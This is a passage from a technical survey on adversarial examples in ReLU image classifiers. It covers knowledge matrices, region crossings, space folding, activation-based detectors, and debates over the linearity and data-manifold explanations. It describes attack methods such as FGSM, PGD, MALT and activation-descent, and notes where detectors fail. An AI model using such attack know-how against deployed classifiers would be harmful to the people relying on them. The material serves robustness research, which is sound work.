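To follow the slope and the constant together, one can put them in a single matrix. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) introduced what it calls the knowledge matrix, and Armenta later studied how attacks change it. If the network computes $Jx + c$ on the region around $x$, the matrix is

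$$M(x) = \big[\,J\,\mathrm{diag}(x)\ \big|\ c\,\big].$$

It has one row per class, one column per input coordinate, and a final column for the constant. Each entry before the bar is a slope multiplied by the value of that input coordinate. Adding up a row gives $Jx + c$ for that class, which is its logit. For the small network,

$$M(x) = [\,1,\ -0.2\ |\ 0\,], \qquad M(x') = [\,0.7,\ -2.0\ |\ 1.2\,],$$

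and the sums are 0.8 and −0.1, the outputs from before.

Armenta proves that any two ReLU networks that compute the same function near an input have the same matrix $M$ there, even if their architectures differ, provided the input isn't on a region border of either network. For example, replacing $h_2$ with two identical copies, each with outgoing weight −1.5, leaves the function and $M$ unchanged but doubles the pattern distance, because both copies switch. This makes $M$ a safer basis than pattern distance for comparing networks of different widths. However, $M$ is much larger than an activation pattern, with about 150 million entries for an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes and 224-by-224 colour images.

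The change in $M$ is $[-0.3, -1.8\ |\ 1.2]$, which sums to −0.9, the change in the output. Armenta splits any such change into two perpendicular parts. The visible part spreads each logit's change evenly over the $d+1$ columns, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. What remains has rows that sum to zero, so it can't affect the logits, and Armenta calls it invisible. Here

$$[-0.3,\ -1.8\ |\ 1.2] = [-0.3,\ -0.3\ |\ -0.3] + [\,0,\ -1.5\ |\ 1.5\,].$$

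The squared lengths are 0.27 and 4.5, so the visible part makes up about 6 per cent of the total.

The term "invisible" is too strong for what the split shows, because the visible share mostly reflects the number of columns in $M$. Suppose only $x_1$ changes, from 1.0 to 0.7. The input stays in the same region, $M$ changes by $[-0.3, 0\ |\ 0]$, and the output falls by 0.3. Nothing has cancelled out, yet the visible part is only a third of the change's squared length. On the ImageNet network, a change to one coordinate would have a visible share of 1 in 150,529.

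Armenta therefore uses the coherence,

$$A = \left(\frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert_F}\right)^2,$$

where the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the visible share multiplied by $d+1$. If one coordinate changes and the input stays in its region, $A = 1$ however large the change is. When several coordinates change within a region, their effects on the logits can reinforce each other, which raises $A$ to at most $d$, or cancel, which lowers it. In the small example, $A = 0.81/4.77 \approx 0.17$.

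Without the second hidden unit, the network would compute $x_1 - x_2$ along the attack's path. FGSM would then change $M$ by $[-0.3, -0.3\ |\ 0]$ and the output by −0.6, which gives $A = 2$, the maximum for two coordinates. The low value of $A$ therefore comes from the crossing.

### What a crossing adds

For a straight path from $x$ to $x' = x + \delta$ that crosses borders one at a time, Armenta proves that

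$$M(x') - M(x) = \big[\,\bar J\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\ \big|\ 0\,\big] + \sum_j K_j.$$

Here $\bar J$ is the average Jacobian along the path, and there is one $K_j$ for each crossing. If a unit with sum $v^\top x + \gamma$ turns on at the point $z$, and $u$ is its effect on the logits, then

$$K = u\,\big[\,v^\top \mathrm{diag}(z)\ \big|\ \gamma\,\big].$$

If the unit turns off, the sign reverses. The row sums of $K$ are $u(v^\top z + \gamma)$, which are zero because the unit switches where $v^\top z + \gamma = 0$.

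The small network has $u = -3$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $\gamma = -0.4$, and the crossing is at (0.8, 0.4). The crossing term is therefore $-3 \times [0, 0.4\ |\ {-0.4}] = [0, -1.2\ |\ 1.2]$, whose entries sum to zero. The Jacobian is (1, −1) for two thirds of the path and (1, −4) for the rest, so $\bar J = (1, -2)$ and the smooth term is $[-0.3, -0.6\ |\ 0]$. The entries of the smooth term sum to −0.9, which is the whole change in the output.

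A zero row sum means only that the output doesn't jump at the border. The crossing still affected the output. If $h_2$ had stayed off, $\bar J$ would have been (1, −1) and the class wouldn't have changed. The 0.3 that $h_2$ subtracts from the output is in the smooth term because $\bar J$ already includes the steeper slope after the crossing.

The size of the crossing terms also depends on something rather arbitrary, the zero point of the pixel scale. Suppose preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from both coordinates and the first-layer biases compensate. The network computes the same function of the original image, but now

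$$M(x) = [\,0.5,\ 0.3\ |\ 0\,], \qquad M(x') = [\,0.2,\ 0\ |\ -0.3\,].$$

Every entry falls by 0.3, so $A = 3$ and the invisible part is now zero. Armenta notes that $M$ isn't invariant to such shifts and takes $x$ to be the preprocessed input throughout. Attacks can still be compared on one network with one kind of preprocessing. Once a path crosses borders, a value of $A$ above or below 1 is harder to interpret.

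Armenta also proves that the outputs of two networks with the same architecture can differ by less than any chosen tolerance at every input, even when their matrices at one input are arbitrarily far apart. A tiny but steep kink in the function is enough to cause this. So a large change in $M$ needn't mean that the network treats the image very differently.

For six attacks on three ImageNet networks, the median coherence was at most 0.23. Armenta conjectures that crossings keep it low, and tested this on VGG, another ImageNet classifier, with APGD, DeepFool and Square. Among successful attacks, with the size of the logit change held fixed, images with a larger pattern distance tended to have lower coherence, with rank correlations between −0.30 and −0.34. But when the logit change is fixed, lower coherence is equivalent to a larger change in $M$. A larger perturbation could easily cause both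 this larger change and more switched units, and Armenta acknowledges that the test doesn't fully rule this out.

### Counting crossings along the path

Pattern distance compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't count a unit that switches and then switches back. This can't happen in a network with one hidden layer, where each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line and can pass zero only once. In deeper networks, the rate can change whenever an earlier unit switches, so the sum can pass zero more than once.

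Adding one unit in a second hidden layer to the small network shows how:

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + 5h_2 - 0.5).$$

Along the FGSM path, $h_1$ falls steadily and pulls $g$ down until it turns off. Then $h_2$ turns on and pushes $g$ back up.

| Share of the path covered | Event | Pattern ($h_1$, $h_2$, $g$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | clean input | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0.50 | $g$ turns off | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.67 | $h_2$ turns on | 1, 1, 0 |
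| 0.78 | $g$ turns on | 1, 1, 1 |

The path has three crossings, but the pattern distance is 1. In general, the pattern distance $H$ is at most the number of crossings $N$. Without max-pooling, $H$ and $N$ are either both odd or both even, because a unit that ends in a different state has switched an odd number of times and any other unit has switched an even number of times. This rule can fail with max-pooling, because a window can switch twice and end on a third value.

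Both statements assume that units switch one at a time. Armenta states this as a hypothesis and doesn't prove it for deep networks. It fails if two units are identical, or if a second-layer unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$ with no bias, because that unit switches exactly where $h_2$ does. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that neighbouring regions can differ in more than one unit for reasons like these. Jamil and colleagues had treated regions as neighbours only if their patterns differ in exactly one unit.

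### Space folding

Lewandowski and colleagues wanted to measure how often a straight line through input space doubles back in the space of patterns. If $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ are the patterns along the line and $d_H$ is the Hamming distance, their folding measure is

$$\chi = 1 - \frac{\max_i d_H(\pi_1, \pi_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} d_H(\pi_i, \pi_{i+1})}.$$

The numerator is the furthest the path gets from its starting pattern, and the denominator is the total distance it travels. The two are equal, giving $\chi = 0$, exactly when no unit switches more than once. In that case, every switch takes the path further from the start, and pattern distance counts every switch. In the network with the extra unit, the path travels a total distance of 3 and gets at most 2 away from its start, so $\chi = 1/3$.

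The value of $\chi$ can depend on the direction of the path. Lewandowski, Pisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks*, use the path 000, 111, 001 as an example. Its total length is 3 + 2 = 5 and its maximum distance from 000 is 3, so $\chi = 1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. The reversed path has the same length, but its maximum distance from its starting point, 001, is 2, so $\chi = 1 - 2/5 = 0.6$. In their experiments, the values for the two directions became more similar as networks grew, and they conjecture that the difference disappears in the limit.

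They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and measured $\chi$ between pairs of inputs. With 60 hidden units in total, between 40 and 80 per cent of the paths had no folding. With more units, that share fell towards zero. Units that switch back are therefore common on long paths in larger networks, and pattern distance underestimates the number of crossings there. An adversarial perturbation is much shorter than the line between two different digits, so the underestimate may be smaller for attacks. Sampling adds a further error, because the 2025 version of the method checks only equally spaced points and misses a unit that switches off and on again between two of them.

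The 2026 paper also defines an interaction coefficient, which compares the folding of a path with the folding of its two pieces. For a path $\Gamma_1$ followed by a path $\Gamma_2$,

$$I(\Gamma_1,\Gamma_2) = \big|\chi(\Gamma_1\oplus\Gamma_2) - \chi(\Gamma_1) - \chi(\Gamma_2)\big|,$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two. Cutting 000, 111, 001 at 111 leaves two pieces with no folding, so $I = 0.4$. The pieces can also fold more than the whole. The path 000, 001, 111, 101 has $\chi = 1/4$, but if one cuts it at 001, the pieces have 0 and 1/3, so $I = 1/12$. The absolute value makes these two situations look alike. Lewandowski and colleagues chose $I$ on the hunch that a ragged decision boundary would make it sensitive to attacks, and in a small test on MNIST fives and sevens it was higher for unperturbed images than for attacked ones. They didn't measure the raggedness of the boundary itself, so the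 link to it is still a guess.

They also propose the average of $\chi$ in the two directions as a distance between inputs, and give a proof that it satisfies the triangle inequality. The proof can't be right, because on the path 000, 111, 001, both steps have distance 0, but the distance from 000 to 001 is 0.5.

### Detecting attacks from on/off states

If attacks switch units in a consistent way, a classifier should be able to detect adversarial images from the activation pattern alone. *SafetyNet* (2017) hypothesized that attacks work by producing patterns in late ReLU layers that natural images don't produce. It converted the activations of those layers into discrete codes and trained a support vector machine classifier on the codes to reject adversarial images.

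Jamil and colleagues recorded only whether each unit was on or off. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, an FGSM copy of each with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and DAmageNet, a public set of 50,000 adversarial images made from the same photographs. They looked for units that were on for nearly all clean images and off for nearly all adversarial ones, or the reverse. No unit separated the two sets perfectly. For FGSM, the largest differences in how often a unit was on were about 60 percentage points, so the attack switched those units in at least about 60 per cent of the images. For DAmageNet, the largest differences were about 40 points.

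Their detector takes a vote among selected units. It selects those that are in one state for at least a share $\lambda$ of the clean training images and in the opposite state for at least the same share of the adversarial ones. A new image counts as clean if at least half of these units are in their usual clean state. With $\lambda = 0.77$, only five units qualified for FGSM, but they classified about 83 per cent of the validation images correctly. Lowering the threshold added many weaker units and improved accuracy. Test accuracy was 89.84 per cent for FGSM with $\lambda = 0.54$ and 90.81 per cent for DAmageNet with $\lambda = 0.61$.

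These figures come from equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. At $\lambda = 0.54$, the detector flagged 96 per cent of the FGSM images in the validation set, but also 14 per cent of the clean ones. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, only about 6 per cent of the images it flagged would be adversarial. Each test used the same attack as the detector's training, and neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

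The second of the 17 layers supplied the most voting units, which seems to conflict with *SafetyNet*'s focus on late layers, but that layer has eight times as many units as each of the last three. The five most discriminating units were in the ninth and tenth layers.

In a follow-up, *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a linear support vector machine to separate clean from adversarial images by the bits from the last ReLU layer of ResNet-50. The classifier's accuracy was above 95 per cent, at least as high as with the activation values of the penultimate layer, and it needed fewer features. In the same layer, 1,000 selected bits distinguished clean images of fish from clean images of snakes with 99 per cent accuracy, so it isn't surprising that an attack that changes the predicted class switches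 units there.

The 2022 paper had left open whether such a detector responds to attacks in particular or to any unusual image. Results for the knowledge-matrix detector in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* are mixed. In one experiment, it flagged 1,292 of 1,293 FGSM images, but also 1,005 of 1,006 images altered with Gaussian noise. In another, it flagged 3,005 of 3,297 FGSM images and only 281 of 2,893 noisy ones. The detector also missed nearly all images from some attacks. In the first experiment, it flagged only 10 of 450 images from Pixle, which rearranges pixels.

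Some work studies activation patterns for purposes other than detection. In *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns*, Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues (2025) build a graph with one node per region and an edge between any two regions whose patterns differ in one unit. On two toy two-dimensional datasets, splitting this graph in two recovered the decision boundary once they gave more weight to regions with more training points.

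Armenta has since compared detectors directly on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison tested six standard detectors on 16 attacks, with either the knowledge matrix or the penultimate activations as input. The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the best detector for each attack, the activations averaged 0.918 and the knowledge matrix 0.798, and the activations scored higher on all 16 attacks. The activations' arbitrary scales do little harm here, because each detector learns what is normal from clean images in the same network.

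## The account from linearity, and the case that region crossings matter

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models, which are themselves vulnerable when the input has enough coordinates. Researchers had previously attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. However, a ReLU network is exactly affine only within a single region, and an adversarial perturbation usually crosses many region borders. The dispute is about how much those crossings contribute to the attack.

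### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs, and its weights have average magnitude $m$. An attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the unit's sum by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight is 0.02 or −0.02 and each value can change by up to 8/255, a perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights changes the weighted sum by about 1.93. Noise of the same size with random signs would typically change it by only 0.035, because most of the contributions cancel. The clean image's contributions mostly cancel too. If its pixel values vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.25, independently of the signs of the weights, this variation typically contributes about 0.28. So the perturbation moves each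 pixel by an eighth of its standard deviation but moves the sum about seven times as far as the image's own variation does. Aligned changes grow in proportion to $n$, the number of input values, and unaligned ones in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the factor of seven becomes about 49 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph.

Trained weights do depend on the data, which makes the clean contribution larger than this, but linear models still fail badly in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two MNIST classifiers that had no hidden units, and therefore no region boundaries to cross. The first, a logistic regression trained to tell threes from sevens, had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on clean images and 99 per cent on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the brightness range. The second, a linear softmax classifier for all ten digits, got 99.9 per cent of its FGSM images wrong.

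For deep networks, the argument is less direct. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers chose ReLUs partly because nearly linear units are easy to train, and that sigmoid networks also operate mostly in a nearly linear range. Their main evidence is that a single step along the signs of the gradient at the clean input is often enough to cause a misclassification. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87 per cent of FGSM images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent.

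But a successful single step shows only that the clean gradient points in a harmful direction, and the gradient may still change a lot along the way. In the small network, extrapolating with the clean Jacobian gives an output of 0.2 for the FGSM input, but the region crossing lowers it to −0.1. The same extrapolation gives a required attack budget of 0.4, but 0.28 is enough.

### Theorems about random networks

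The linear account has its firmest support in networks with random weights, where one can prove how much the gradient changes. The simplest case has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $k$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x).$$

Each $w_j$ is a Gaussian random vector of length about 1, each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has length $\sqrt d$. The output then typically has size about 1, and the gradient has length about 0.7. If the gradient stayed the same, a step of length one or two would usually flip the output's sign. For $d = 3{,}072$ the input has length about 55, so the step is only a few per cent of the input's length. A random network hasn't learned any classes, so an adversarial input here means a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign.

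Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that adversarial inputs exist at a distance of about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. They find these inputs using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

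*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example when the network has a single hidden layer. For ReLUs, the result holds when that layer has between about $d\log^2 d$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$ units. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri) extended this to any fixed depth, if the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removed the upper limit on width by showing that the network only has to be nearly linear along the gradient's direction, not everywhere around the input.

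These results are for fully connected networks, whereas most image classifiers are convolutional. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a single-step result for random convolutional networks of fixed depth. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, but they conjecture that the result also holds for ReLUs. They note that changing the prediction of even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of order $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, so these distances are about as small as they could be.

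The proof by Bubeck and colleagues compares the real network with an affine one. Take a step along the gradient that would change the output by $\eta$ if the gradient stayed constant. The actual change then satisfies

$$\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \eta\big| \;\le\; |\eta|\,\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\lVert\delta\rVert}\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}.$$

If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length within that distance, at least nine tenths of the intended change happens. If $\eta$ is also several times the size of $f(x)$ and has the opposite sign, the output must change sign. In the small network the Jacobian changes from (1, −1) to (1, −4), so the ratio on the right is $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.1$, and the inequality doesn't guarantee any of the intended change.

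### How a network can cross many borders and stay nearly linear

For a ReLU network, the hard part is showing that the gradient barely changes, because it jumps at every region crossing. Each hidden unit's sum has a typical size of 1, and a perturbation of length 1 that doesn't depend on the weights changes it by about $1/\sqrt d$. The chance that the unit switches is then about $1/(\pi\sqrt d)$, or 0.57 per cent for a CIFAR-10-sized input, so roughly 570 units would switch in a layer of 100,000.

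Each switch adds a vector of length $1/\sqrt k \approx 0.003$ to the gradient or removes one. These vectors point in random directions, so 570 of them add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt{570}\times 0.003 \approx 0.08$, or 11 per cent of the gradient's length. With a million units there would be 5,700 switches, and the gradient would still change by 11 per cent. If the 570 vectors all pointed the same way, the pattern distance would still be 570, but their total length would be 1.8, more than twice that of the gradient.

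So a large pattern distance doesn't refute the linear account. The account's accuracy depends on whether the changes from different crossings cancel or reinforce each other. The small network can't be used to settle this, because only one of its two hidden units switches, so there is no other change to cancel the effect.

A real attack depends on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues prove that the gradient changes little under every perturbation within a certain distance. Their proof requires demanding conditions. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and a 10 per cent chance of failure allowed, even a 224-by-224 colour photograph has too few coordinates to meet them. In their experiments, the attack succeeded at much smaller sizes. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples. Networks with up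 to six hidden layers behaved the same way, though they had to be larger.

Daniely and Schacham's theorem gives the linear account only limited support, because the proof shows that the gradient stays large but not that it keeps its direction. Within the relevant distance, only about $\log d$ of the clearly active units in a layer can turn off, and the rest are enough to keep the gradient from shrinking. Gradient flow can then follow the gradient as its direction changes, so a network could behave as the proof describes and still be far from linear along the attack's path.

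Depth is a further complication because a switch in an early layer changes the inputs to all later layers. Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient into one term for each layer and show that each term is small. They also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. In a random network with at least $d^3$ layers (about 29 billion for CIFAR-10), all sufficiently wide, the output is nearly the same for every input of a given length, so no adversarial inputs exist.

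### Three distance scales

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish microscopic, mesoscopic and macroscopic distances from an input. They call any distance much smaller than 1 microscopic, and a few ReLUs may switch within it. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses the same three names but defines the microscopic distance as the one within which no ReLU switches.

| Scale | Distance from an input of length $\sqrt d$ | Behaviour of a ReLU network |
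|---|---|---|
| Microscopic (Melamed and colleagues' definition) | before the first crossing | exactly affine |
| Mesoscopic | beyond the first crossing, but far below $\sqrt d$ | disputed |
| Macroscopic | comparable to $\sqrt d$ | strongly nonlinear |

Adversarial perturbations belong to the middle scale. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, with every value at 0.5, has length 27.7, and an $L_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 has length 1.7. Rescaling the image to length $\sqrt d \approx 55$ increases the perturbation's length to 3.5. In the random network with 100,000 hidden units, a straight path of that length would cross about 2,000 borders, the first typically within 0.002 of the start. The network is affine until the first crossing, but that is typically less than a thousandth of the path.

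Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradient changes at the middle scale in trained networks, using

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert\nabla N(x+v)-\nabla N(x)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla N(x)\rVert},$$

where $N$ is the network. This is the ratio from the proof above. It is about 0.11 in the random network after a step of length 1, and 2.1 in the small network. They tested one classifier on CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and one on ImageNet, with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. When they moved in a random direction, $\alpha$ stayed very small. When they moved in an adversarial direction it was larger, because many small changes in the gradient accumulated, and it varied a lot between images.

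That difference counts against a simple version of the linear account, because the gradient is least stable in the directions that attacks use. Melamed and colleagues still see support for near-linearity in the averages, which were almost the same for both datasets even though ImageNet inputs have about 50 times as many coordinates. However, their own definition of near-linearity requires $\alpha$ to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows, and a constant average doesn't show that. The two networks also differ in architecture, and both were trained to be robust. The ImageNet model, Swin-L, uses smooth GELU activations, so it has no linear regions.

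A second experiment compared the logits along an adversarial path with a linear prediction from the clean image. The curves were similar, but the match was worse for an image that was hard to attack. MALT, the attack that the paper introduces, relies on this similarity. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between that class's logit and the predicted class's by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients, then attacks the nine classes with the smallest results. On Swin-L, MALT left 59.84 per cent of images correctly classified. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, left 59.90 per cent and took about five times as long. In two examples, MALT succeeded with classes that had only the 18th and 52nd highest logits. The clean gradient is useful for choosing a target, but MALT's success doesn't show that this gradient is accurate along the whole path, because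 MALT then runs APGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step.

PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, usually finds higher losses than FGSM. If networks were affine across the whole perturbation budget, recomputing the gradient would not help, because FGSM would already find the best $L_\infty$ perturbation for any chosen pair of classes. The gap between the attacks is especially clear after adversarial training with FGSM, which can produce networks that resist single-step attacks but remain vulnerable to multi-step ones.

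### Attacks that search over activation patterns

If region crossings matter, an attack that accounts for them should do better than one that follows the gradient. Yu and Gao (2024) built such an attack in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*. Their premise is that the gradient contains no information about which units a step will switch, or whether those switches will help.

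Their method gives every hidden unit a variable between 0 and 1 that represents its on/off state, and optimises these variables together with the input. One part of the objective rewards states that would raise the classifier's loss. The other part penalises any variable that differs from the unit's real state, in proportion to the input's distance from the border where that unit switches. When the first part favours switching a unit, the second pulls the input towards that unit's border. The attack can therefore move towards a region that the local gradient doesn't point to.

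On networks with ordinary training, this made little difference. PGD succeeded on 96.78 per cent of MNIST images with a budget of 0.2, and the new attack did about equally well. The two were also close on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although for ImageNet the new attack used state variables only for the last layer. But on an adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD succeeded on 4.92 per cent of images and the new attack on 27.93 per cent.

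This fits a compromise between the two accounts, in which an attack can ignore crossings when the network is easy to fool but has to allow for them when following the gradient at the clean input no longer leads to an error. But Yu and Gao compared their method only with FGSM and PGD, so a stronger gradient attack such as APGD might have closed some of the gap. Their attack also used more computation, with each step taking about 17 times as long as a PGD step on MNIST.

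Their ablation tests also leave the cause of the gain uncertain. On three random networks, removing the random noise that the method adds to the state variables hurt the result more than cutting the link between those variables and the objective. Some of the gain may therefore come from a more thorough search in general, not from identifying which switches are useful.

### Very large activations and distance from borders

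Crossings would matter less if clean inputs were far from any border. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations keep clean inputs far from borders in some networks. These are values, typically fewer than ten in a layer, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

A massive activation can keep a unit in the next layer from switching because it dominates the unit's sum. Suppose the unit has zero bias, a weight of 0.5 on the massive activation, and other weights with a combined length of 1. If the massive activation is 2.8 and the other activations have a combined length of at most a tenth of that, the massive activation contributes 1.4 to the sum and the others can subtract at most 0.28, so the sum is at least 1.12. Dividing by the length of the full weight vector, 1.12, gives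 a distance of at least 1 from the border where the unit switches.

Fahradyan and colleagues prove a general version of this, but it requires every unit in the layer to have a large enough weight on the massive activation. With random weights and 200 units, the smallest of these weights is typically so small that the massive activation would have to be over 2,000 times the combined length of the others. In their result for a whole network, the required size can also grow exponentially with depth. In practice, moving most units away from their borders may be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

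They count nearby borders with a measure called local complexity. They place pairs of points on opposite sides of an input, at a small fixed distance, and pass them through the network. The measure is the number of units that are on for some of these points and off for others. Because the distance is fixed in input space, rescaling a hidden layer doesn't change the count.

Late in training, local complexity fell while massive activations grew and accuracy under attack improved. This happened in several kinds of network, including a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the Pythia language models. To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four or six largest activations to zero in three trained transformers. The table gives the values before and after this change. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not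 they are correct.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 71.9 → 59.4 | 39.8 → 21.9 | 47.6 → 62.0 |
| Small GPT (text) | 63.5 → 26.0 | 59.4 → 2.0 | 11.7 → 43.1 |
| Pythia 160M (text) | 41.2 → 21.1 | 6.6 → 1.0 | 2,483 → 3,256 |

Zeroing the same number of random activations changed accuracy and consistency by at most about two points. That control is weak because removing an ordinary activation disturbs a layer much less than removing one that is hundreds of times larger. The large drops in clean accuracy suggest that zeroing the massive activations caused general damage to the networks, and a damaged network may change its predictions easily for reasons unrelated to borders. The evidence is also indirect for ReLU networks, since Pythia uses GELU.

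If the argument is right, these networks became more robust as they became more linear around each input. This seems to contradict the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but linearity alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. An affine two-class classifier resists every $L_\infty$ perturbation within $\varepsilon$ if

$$|f(x)| > \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1,$$

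where the right-hand side is the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. A linear classifier is vulnerable when its gradient is large compared with its output. Bartlett and colleagues point out that researchers have built defences on both ideas. One approach to adversarial training tries to remove near-linearity, while another preserves it and makes the network robust to single steps.

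### What each account predicts for the activations

Montanari and Wu's proof lets us work out what the displacement should look like in a wide random network. A gradient step that lowers the output changes each active hidden unit in two main ways. It shifts the unit slightly against the sign of its outgoing weight, which lowers the output. It also shifts the unit by a random-looking amount unrelated to that weight, which has almost no effect on the output.

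The second part grows with the layer's width. With ten times as many hidden units as inputs, it makes up about five sixths of the displacement's squared length. A random perturbation of the same length would produce this part and almost nothing else, so its displacement would be only about 9 per cent shorter than the adversarial one, and it would switch nearly as many units. In such a network, one could tell whether a perturbation was adversarial from the displacement's direction relative to the outgoing weights, but hardly from its length or the pattern distance.

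If the linear account is right, an attack should also still work when the activation pattern is frozen, with every unit kept in the on/off state it has for the clean input. In a nearly linear network, the frozen output for the adversarial input should be close to the real one. For the same reason, doubling a short perturbation should roughly double the displacement. One perturbation should also work for many inputs. Bubeck and colleagues note that in their ReLU model the direction $\sum_j a_j w_j$, which doesn't depend on the input, could replace the gradient.

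If region crossings cause the attack's effect, freezing the activation pattern should undo much of it. In the small network, freezing undoes a third of the fall in the output and reverses the change of class. Adversarial perturbations should also switch more units than random perturbations of equal length, or switch units whose effects on the output reinforce each other. Robust networks should have fewer crossings within a given perturbation budget, as the argument about massive activations implies.

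The low coherence that Armenta measured on ImageNet is consistent with both accounts. The knowledge matrix multiplies slopes by full pixel values, so even a small change in the slopes can outweigh the direct effect of a small perturbation.

### From random weights to trained ones

In random networks, the changes from different region crossings cancel because the signs of the outgoing weights are unrelated to the incoming weights. Training relates the two, so the changes may start to reinforce each other. Training can also increase the output relative to the gradient, which moves the decision boundary further away. The theorems' conclusion does not hold for all weights, because adversarial training can produce networks of the same architecture that resist attacks on many images. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

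Some evidence suggests that the theorem's distances also apply to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to separate odd from even MNIST digits. They rescaled every image to length 28, and gradient descent found an adversarial input a few units away for most of the 1,000 images they tested. This matches the scale in the theorem, but they didn't measure whether the gradient stayed the same along the path.

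Theorems about trained networks need other restrictions. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable after training if they fit a training set of at most about $\sqrt d$ examples. For CIFAR-10, that limit is about 55 images, but the training set has 50,000.

Melamed and colleagues allow any number of training examples but assume they all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Their network has one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights into that layer. Gradient descent changes these weights by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the parts of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their random starting values. The network remains nearly linear in those directions after training, and the proof closely follows the one for random networks. The proof requires a smooth activation function whose slope never falls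 below some positive constant, which rules out ReLU. It also doesn't cover directions within the subspace, where training does change the weights.

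## The account that adversarial inputs leave the region occupied by natural data

Natural images fill very little of the space of possible images. An array of random pixel values almost always looks like static. Many researchers therefore assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A classifier trains only on points near this surface, so its behaviour elsewhere may be largely unconstrained. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this idea but disagree about the shape of the decision boundary near the data.

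### Pockets, tilted boundaries and dimples

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial inputs occupy pockets of very low probability. A test set would almost never contain such an input, yet one would lie close to every image, just as a rational number lies close to every real number. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that sorts numbers by sign but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier would almost certainly pass a random test, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. The paper objects that this account doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

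Measurements also count against the idea that adversarial inputs lie in isolated pockets. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close, then measured the distance to the boundary in random directions between them. The boundary was usually close in those directions too, and its distance grew smoothly as they added directions. They had to exclude boundary points with invalid pixel values, which removed up to 60 per cent of the sampled directions for the ordinarily trained network.

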